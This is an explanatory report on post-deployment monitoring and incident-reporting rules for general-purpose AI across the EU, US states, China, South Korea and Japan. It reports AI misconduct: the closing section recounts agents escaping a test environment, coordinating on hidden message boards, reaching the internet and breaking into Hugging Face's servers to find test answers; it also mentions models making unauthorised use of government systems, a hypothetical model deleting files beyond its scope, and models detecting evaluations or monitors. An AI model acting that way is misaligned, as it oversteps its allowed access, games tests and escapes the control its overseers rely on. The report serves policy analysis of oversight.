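# Post-deployment incident monitoring for general-purpose AI: mechanisms, institutions and capacity

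## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why might governments need it?

Post-deployment monitoring is the collection of information about an AI system once people have begun to use it. It covers who uses the system and for what, how it behaves, and what harm follows. Software engineers monitored their running systems long before today's AI, but governments took up the subject later, mainly because of general-purpose models. These models, also called foundation models, include the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. They can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. The same model may draft emails in one product and screen job applicants in another, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. The EU's AI Act and California's law SB 53 now require some developers to report certain events (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., *Open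 Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Some researchers want governments to collect much more information.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation". The term "post-deployment" is slightly misleading, because a developer's staff may use a model before the public does, and a model can cause harm while it is still being tested. For that reason, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident without reference to the release date.

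### Who can see what

Several companies can be involved in delivering an AI model to its user. For example, users of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and edits code, can choose among models that include Anthropic's Claude. GitHub's documentation from July 2026 lists three hosts for the Claude models, meaning companies that run them on their servers and answer requests: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Anthropic itself. GitHub is the application provider, the company that builds the product around the model, and the programmer is the user. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) also includes people who are affected by the product but never use it, such as the customers of a shop whose website the programmer maintains.

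Each party can usually see and control only the components that it manages itself (*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, 2026). Anthropic knows how it trained and tested the model. The hosts know how many requests arrive and from which business customers. GitHub knows its users and what they ask for. Only the programmer is likely to find out whether the code worked, and the shop's customers may never learn that an AI system wrote it.

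Contracts can change which companies see a model's prompts and outputs. On Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, the developer hands over its software and AWS runs a copy in accounts that the developer cannot enter. In April 2026 AWS therefore told customers that developers had no access to their prompts or the model's answers. By June, AWS was also describing a setting that shares this data with the developer, and certain models were available only to customers who accepted it. GitHub Copilot has a similar exception for one model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic keeps that model's prompts and outputs so that it can run classifiers (automatic filters) for harmful use, while GitHub's existing retention agreements cover the other Claude models. A regulator who asks a developer how people use its models may therefore get a full answer about some of them and very little about others.

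Other products have shorter or longer chains. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT. Mistral developed Mistral Large, and Microsoft hosts it. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the hardest to monitor. A cloud company that runs one still has records, but nobody has them when thousands of people run the model on their own machines.

### Three kinds of information

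*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this scattered knowledge into three kinds. *Model integration and usage information*, usually held by hosts, covers which companies build which models into their products, in what sectors and places, and how heavily they use them. *Application usage information*, usually held by application providers, covers what happens inside a product and comes from logs, user feedback and field tests. *Impact and incident information* covers harms, near misses and slower effects such as changes in employment. Much of it has to come from observing effects in the world, because no company's servers record it. The paper's candidate data points range from the size of a model's user base to anonymised chat logs.

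They argue mainly for linking the three. For example, recruiters might screen CVs with a language model and reject some applicants because of their names. One applicant's complaint would establish very little, but application logs could show what the recruiters asked the model to do. Integration data could show that a handful of systems screen CVs for a large share of employers, in which case an applicant would face the same bias at many employers. Usage figures would also help in interpreting the number of incidents, since fifty complaints are alarming after ten thousand uses but perhaps unremarkable after ten billion.

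Stein and colleagues also use "interconnected" to mean that the information from monitoring is linked to some remedy. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level data on a drug with individual doctors' observations, and can then add a warning label or take the drug off the market. Incident reporting in hospitals works best where standard corrective actions follow a report.

This is a proposal, though, and its examples of linked monitoring data come from other fields. Drugs are easier to trace because the name is on the packet and a doctor has usually prescribed them. To link data about AI, an authority would need records from several companies that all identify the same model and version, and the Copilot case suggests that one of those records will often be missing or inaccessible.

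### From hazard to harm

People in the field use "incident" loosely, often without distinguishing the four stages that Wei and Heim separate. A hypothetical case can pass through all four.

A developer trains a coding model that, when asked to free up disk space, occasionally deletes files outside the folder the user named. This tendency is a *hazard*, a condition or capability that enables a system to cause harm, even if nobody has noticed it. After the model's release, a firm that maintains software for medical clinics gives it access to live patient records. This creates a *situation*, in which a system with a hazard is used in an environment where the hazard can cause harm. One evening the model issues a command that would erase a clinic's medication records, but its account happens to lack permission to delete anything. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but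 did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control. A month later, the model issues the same kind of command at another clinic, where its account does have permission. It deletes the records and a patient gets the wrong dose, which makes this a *harm event*.

Wei and Heim call the first two stages issues and reserve "incident" for the last two. The practical reason is that different people find issues and incidents. A tester can discover the hazard before anything has gone wrong. The near miss and the harm event come to light only through real-world use, and even then someone has to establish that the model, not a careless employee, deleted the records. In this case the clinic would know about the loss, the software firm might know about the command, and the developer might not know about either.

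Most incidents are probably near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It is unknown whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. Several of the main incident definitions, including the EU's "serious incident", rest mostly on harm that has already occurred.

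### Telling and looking

If the software firm in that example had told an authority about the failed deletion, this would have been *reporting*. Wei and Heim use the term for one-way communication, through a formal channel, from someone who knows of an incident to an institution responsible for oversight. *Monitoring* means actively looking for incidents. Sidhu and colleagues define incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets an organisation detect an incident and then understand its causes. Developers do this in layers. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers in real time, and slower, more expensive ones examine whatever the first layer flagged. Developers also periodically review stored logs for patterns that both layers missed.

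Neither activity works well without the other. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, raised 38.3% of production incidents. Many of these service failures will have injured nobody, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much harm the monitors miss. Diffuse harms should be even harder for monitors to catch. For example, if a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to one group of people, each conversation may look fine on its own.

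"Monitoring" also has a wider and a narrower sense. Rao and colleagues use it to mean measuring an AI system and the components immediately around it, and they deliberately exclude adoption and broad economic trends. Stein and colleagues include adoption as one of the three things to measure. A company could measure everything in the narrower definition, and a government still wouldn't know how much its hospitals depend on that company's model.

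### Learning and accountability

An authority that receives a report can use it to stop the event from happening again (*safety learning*) or to hold someone responsible (*accountability*). Wei and Heim examined nine safety-critical industries in the United States and found that systems serving both purposes are rare, because the two goals call for opposite designs. People volunteer their mistakes when they expect no punishment, whereas a regulator that wants to punish needs names and the power to compel reports and impose fines.

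US aviation keeps voluntary safety reporting separate from enforcement. Pilots and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by the space agency NASA. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes the reporters' identities. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. As evidence for the accountability approach, Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because having to report breaches deterred careless practice. Each approach therefore has some supporting evidence, but that evidence concerns different outcomes in different industries and does not establish which one a government should choose for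 AI.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers test their models before release, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why this cannot establish how a model will behave afterwards. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a test that finds no problems covers only a sample of the model's behaviour. Users also do things that testers did not think of. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use.

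A model's surroundings also change after deployment. A model connected to a web browser or another tool may gain abilities it lacked in the laboratory, and Stein and Dunlop point out that nobody can anticipate the consequences of two AI systems interacting by testing only one of them. The tester of the hypothetical coding model could have run the disk-space request a hundred times in a tidy test folder and seen nothing odd.

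These are good arguments for both testing and monitoring, but weaker ones for relying on monitoring alone. A model that can recognise a test may also be able to recognise a monitor, and Rao and colleagues list the detection of deceptive behaviour among the unsolved barriers. Monitoring also starts late: by the time it detects the clinic's problem, the hazard is already present where it can cause harm. Monitoring is particularly useful for showing what went wrong in use, so that the next round of tests includes it.

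Stein and colleagues argue that governments should monitor AI after deployment because everyone else lacks either the data or the motive. Civil society groups run the public incident databases, but they work from public sources. Companies have the data but little reason to publish it. A government can compel disclosure, receive voluntary reports as a neutral party and pay for the follow-up. Accident investigation by transport safety boards has sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. This suggests that an authority with a legal mandate but little capacity may achieve much less.

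### What it costs

Privacy is the most serious objection to monitoring. People tell chatbots things that they would not tell an official, and Stein and Dunlop, who favour monitoring, accept that government scanning of consumers' chats limits political freedom. They compare the extreme version with the much-criticised proposals to scan WhatsApp messages on users' devices. Removing names helps only partly, since the times and details of activity in an incident report may still identify someone. The objection applies less to most of the data points that Stein and colleagues propose, which are totals with no personal content, but chat logs are an exception. One possible compromise is to limit usage monitoring to businesses that deploy autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

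Companies also worry about commercial secrecy, because figures on usage by sector or region would show rivals where the gaps in the market are. Stein and colleagues respond that limited publication might be good for competition. They add that where governments have promised total confidentiality in monitoring other products, commercial interests have come into conflict with public safety.

Compliance also costs money, and it matters who pays. Monitoring can be of low quality when an industry pays for its own, while independent monitors need both money and access. Participants in NIST's workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense.

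Finally, a precise account of how somebody talked a model into assisting with a cyberattack can help the next attacker. But safety learning depends on sharing reports. Wei and Heim suggest a partial solution, which is to distinguish security vulnerabilities from safety hazards. Circulating vulnerabilities carries risks, while circulating hazards is essential to learning, though in practice one event can involve both.

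### The state of practice in 2026

The NIST report, by Rao and colleagues at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the broadest survey of current practice. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They then sorted what they had learned into six categories of monitoring.

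| Category | What it asks | A difficulty that participants or the literature raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliable correct answers to check outputs against are often missing |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs lie scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact, and is it transparent to them? | Operators know little about who the users are or what they intend |
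| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | A system may behave differently when it detects observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wide effects on people? | Harm may spread over thousands of people, with no single visible case |

Some problems are common to all six. Practitioners lack trusted standards for what to measure and how, and they struggle to hire people who can do the work. Companies share information poorly, and one participant still did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Another complained that incident monitoring depends too heavily on newspaper coverage. Open-weight models were described as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

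These views come from near-verbatim notes of what people who chose to attend the workshop said, and they do not measure how common or important each problem is. The literature review also stops at June 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the same basic problem, that the field has no agreement on how to analyse incident data or compare it over time. The workshop participants also had not settled who should do the monitoring or, as one of them asked, who can act if it finds something.

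## What must developers report, to whom and how fast?

As of December 2026, developers of the largest general-purpose models must report at least some incidents to the AI Office in the EU, the European Commission body that supervises such models, and to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California. Offices in New York and Illinois will begin taking reports on 1 January 2027. Most of these duties apply only after someone has been harmed, so they exclude most near misses. In October 2026 the White House demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, but its statement did not define an incident or specify a penalty.

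### The EU's duty for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places some obligations on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers whose models pose *systemic risk*. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Commission can add models below that threshold if they have similar capabilities or impact, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

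Article 55(1)(c) applies only to this group. Developers must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. They must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't specify a number of days.

Under Article 3, a *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

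- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Because the definition includes harm caused "indirectly", the coding model's deletion of records in the hypothetical clinic case could be a serious incident if the wrong dose that followed seriously harmed the patient. The failed deletion at the first clinic harmed nobody, so it falls outside the definition. The item on fundamental rights requires no physical or financial damage, so a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify.

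The definition refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 regulates models. A model becomes part of a system when someone, often another company, adds an interface and puts it to use. A developer may therefore have to report an event inside a customer's product, where it can see very little of what happens.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the numbers that the Act leaves out. Independent experts wrote it, and signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show it some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

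Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, which starts before its release. The time they have for the first report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems;
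- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The time limit for the first report begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. For example, a developer that learned on 1 March that its model had contributed to a death would have until 11 March to send the first report. If it sent the report that day, an update would be due by 8 April. If it then resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report would be due by 19 June.

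The Act's own definition includes nothing equivalent to the five-day item. Someone who steals a model's weights may not harm anybody for months, if ever. Signatories have promised to report a serious theft anyway, but a company that never signed could argue that the Act does not require it to.

A deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident does little if the developer never learns of it. The Code partly addresses this. Signatories are supposed to look for incidents in outside sources, such as police reports, news coverage, social media and incident databases, and to make it easier for customers and users to report incidents, for example by telling them which channels exist. But the Code does not give the developer a right to see a customer's logs, so someone in the clinic's position would still have to make the connection and report it.

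The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Officials who receive a report must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in it.

### High-risk systems have a separate rule

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents and uses the same definition as Article 55, but it covers *high-risk AI systems*, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses borrowers or acts as a safety component in machinery. The provider of the finished system must report, and it may be a small software firm with no model of its own.

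The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, a national product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. It must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It has at most two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, ten days for a death and fifteen days for everything else. Here these periods can start when the organisation using the system learns of the incident, and that organisation must itself inform the provider immediately. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

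For example, a recruitment firm might sell a CV-screening tool that runs on another company's very large model. If the tool discriminated unlawfully, the firm might have to report it to a national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55. If the firm instead sold a recipe assistant that ran on a small model, neither article would apply, even if a recipe poisoned someone. The high-risk rules also take effect later than the rules for models.

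### One definition in three American states

California became the first US state to require incident reports from developers of the most capable models when its governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, but she had negotiated changes with lawmakers, so a later version will take effect instead. That version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's. The amendments were signed on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Illinois came third in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, whose final text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Springfield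 Business Journal described the bill as modelled on the other two.

All three laws define a *critical safety incident* in nearly identical words. It is any one of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
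4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

*Catastrophic risk* has a demanding definition of its own. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

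- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The legislatures excluded information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of the model and other software if the model's own contribution was not material. They also do not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

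These definitions leave large gaps. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, this would not be a critical safety incident under the first category, although signatories of the EU's Code would have to report it within five days. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", which is a problem because a single injury is enough in that category. The term could cover only a model that escapes its developer's systems, or it could also cover a coding model that deletes a clinic's files against its user's wishes. The second category requires a risk of harm to more than 50 people, but the laws do not specify whether the resulting harm must also reach that scale.

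Only the deception category can apply before any harm has occurred, and it is narrow. A developer does not have to report that its model lied in a test designed to provoke lying. If the model disabled a monitor during ordinary work inside the company, the developer would make the initial judgement about whether this demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. The state will usually not know about the event unless the developer or an employee reports it.

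The whistleblower section of California's SB 53 defines incidents more broadly than the reporting section does. It covers all foundation models and includes weight thefts that cause only property damage. The law protects employees responsible for handling the risk of incidents under this broader definition, but the definition does not add to what companies must report.

### Which companies and models the state laws cover

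All three states define a *frontier developer* as one that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

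All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model above the threshold would therefore have to report, but would not face those penalties if it didn't.

The duty also depends on the model. A large developer does not have to report incidents involving its smaller models, even the one that most people use. California and Illinois encourage such reports, but New York's text does not. Since the threshold is based on computing power rather than ability, a developer with more efficient training methods could build a very capable model that falls below it. California has at least planned for this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend updates.

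Hosts and application providers do not have to report under these laws unless they are also frontier developers. But each law requires the state to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. A hospital or software firm could report as a member of the public, but it would need to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and it may know very little about the model.

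New York's law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

### Fifteen days or 72 hours

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, described New York's shorter limit as part of another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal standard. Illinois later adopted the same limit as New York, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out.

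The start of the reporting period could matter as much as its length. In Illinois the period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay it by postponing a formal conclusion. New York's text contains the same test but offers an alternative, 72 hours from a *determination* that an incident has occurred, and does not specify which prevails when they differ. California's law refers only to discovery. A developer that spends three weeks working out whether its model really deceived anyone could plausibly argue in California that it discovered the incident at the end of the three weeks, but this would be much harder to argue in Illinois.

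All three states have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer must disclose a critical safety incident within 24 hours of finding that it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that New York's amendments kept this rule. The disclosure goes to an authority suited to the incident, such as the police or a public safety agency, which may not be the office that handles ordinary reports. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so urgency does not make a dangerous event reportable if it fits none of the four categories in the definition.

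From January 2027, a developer that operates in New York, Illinois and California will have 72 hours after learning of an incident to report it to New York and Illinois, and 15 days to report it to California. Most companies will probably send all three states the same report at once, so California's 15-day limit would matter mainly for incidents with no connection to the other two states.

The initial report can be very short. Each state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but none of the states requires an interim or final report like those in the EU's Code. New York's office may use its rule-making power to ask for information after an incident. Without such a rule, a developer could submit a few sentences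 within three days and add nothing later.

Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. Summaries are due every three months by default. A developer can propose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement. These summaries could alert officials to a hazard before anybody is hurt, although the developer both assesses the risk and writes the summary.

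### Recipients, confidentiality and penalties

California's reports go to Cal OES. New York's go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois requires developers to report both to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security.

All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so the public will not see the reports themselves. The California Legislature said that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. In California and Illinois, officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office has more freedom, as it may send reports to other governmental bodies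 at its discretion and can choose whether to weigh trade secrets. It must consider sending reports to the attorney general.

Each state will instead publish or circulate an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated incidents. California's first is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. If only a few companies file reports, these summaries may have to be very vague to preserve anonymity.

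None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the people affected by an incident. None contains a safe harbour, a promise that officials will not use a good-faith report to penalise the company that sent it. In Illinois, the attorney general both receives the reports and brings the cases. In Wei and Heim's terms, the laws compel reporting, as accountability systems do, but keep the reports as confidential as a safety-learning system would.

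The fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer that fails to report an incident in California faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the EU's ceiling of at least 3%. In each state only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws explicitly give private citizens no right to sue for a violation.

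Unlike California, New York and Illinois require large developers to register. A developer must file a statement that names its main owners and three contact people, and pay its share of the scheme's running costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement is modest, but it gives officials someone to call with questions about an incident.

### The federal demand of October 2026

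On 9 October 2026 Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, that its models had made unauthorised use of government and other systems. In one case, a model being tested submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The task force responded with a statement to the whole industry, saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that the process is "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

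This goes well beyond the state laws in some respects. It applies to every AI company, whatever its revenue or model size, and sets no minimum level of harm. The task force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency with the affected organisations and the public, whereas the states keep their reports confidential.

However, the statement is weak as a legal rule. Its only time limit is "immediately", and Curi and colleagues noted that it did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. It refers to a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, and President Trump has called his accord with them "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Companies may still comply, because one of the task force's four leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces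 consumer-protection law, and few developers would want to risk the consequences implied by "will not be tolerated".

Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the task force one to three weeks later. If such events counted as critical safety incidents at all, that delay might have met California's limit, but not the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will impose.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter and began to fill in the details at its first official meeting on 15 October. The task force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. According to Stan, the process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and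 other problems. Several of these would occur before anyone is injured, the stage at which the state laws are weakest. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The participants did not discuss new laws or rules.

A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, including those that happen while a developer is training a model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary, although the White House described its own demand in the same month as compulsory.

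In November the task force softened its approach. Its officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to disclose, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). US aviation's voluntary reporting system works on the same principle. For AI, easing liability is only a recommendation so far, and a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident would want to know which agencies had adopted it and exactly what they had promised.

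A federal process could eventually replace much of the reporting to the states. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that state officials have designated, provided its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would be breaking state law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding on the companies that opted in. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports at the same time as they sent them to the federal government. Illinois also requires the federal scheme to include independent audits, so a reporting process alone would not be enough there.

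### China, South Korea and Japan

China's reporting duties for AI services mainly concern content and cybersecurity. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers such a service to the public and discovers illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. The measures require prompt action but set no deadline in hours.

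China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents set much shorter deadlines than any of the American or European rules. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had one hour to report incidents that officials would grade as "relatively major" or worse, and most other network operators have had four hours. These rules would cover an AI company whose systems were breached or failed badly, but they may not cover a case where a model deceived its developer while every server worked normally.

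South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. This duty is closer to the American states' regular summaries of internal risk than to a deadline for reporting each incident.

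Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 does not require incident reports. The government investigates cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can then give companies guidance or advice. Companies have a general duty to cooperate, but the Act contains no penalties.

The table sets the main rules side by side.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
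| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | At most 2, 10 or 15 days |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES; in emergencies, an appropriate authority | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in emergencies, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
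| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general; in emergencies, an appropriate authority | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| White House demand, October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents", without a definition | Federal officials, through a process assigned to Emil Michael | Immediately |
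| China, generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Illegal content and illegal use | Competent authorities | Promptly |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace authority | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Results of risk management, not each incident | Ministry of Science and ICT | No deadline for individual incidents |
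| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Nobody is obliged to | Government studies cases itself | Not applicable | Not applicable |

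## Which events should trigger a report?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that takes many actions, such as executing code, to complete a task. A California official later said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, and legal analysts disagree about whether it met the EU's. The case is now the main example in the debate over whether legislators set these thresholds too high.

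### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The agents ran on computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended them to work independently. But they found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some then searched outside services for the answers to their test and broke into Hugging Face to get them.

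An unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running OpenAI's already released GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, yet the intrusion grew over the following days. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

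| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission. In late May, an OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage. OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, and agents set up a new message board |
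| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details, break into its servers and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous agent |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI notifies Hugging Face and publicly admits its models' role |
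| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a 23-page report, and OpenAI adds some details |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had already gone to law enforcement but did not know whose agent had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The public therefore first heard of the breach from the victim and learned which company was responsible five days later. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) confirms that OpenAI had also reported the breach to the EU's AI Office by mid-September.

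In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. But according to the August timeline, the alert came eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident. The observations from late May had not alerted the people in charge. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the agents' messages.

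### The test in the state laws

Only California's SB 53 was in force in July, but New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the same analysis applies to all three laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, shortly after OpenAI's admission. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach caused none of these. Only the remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, could apply, and it has three elements.

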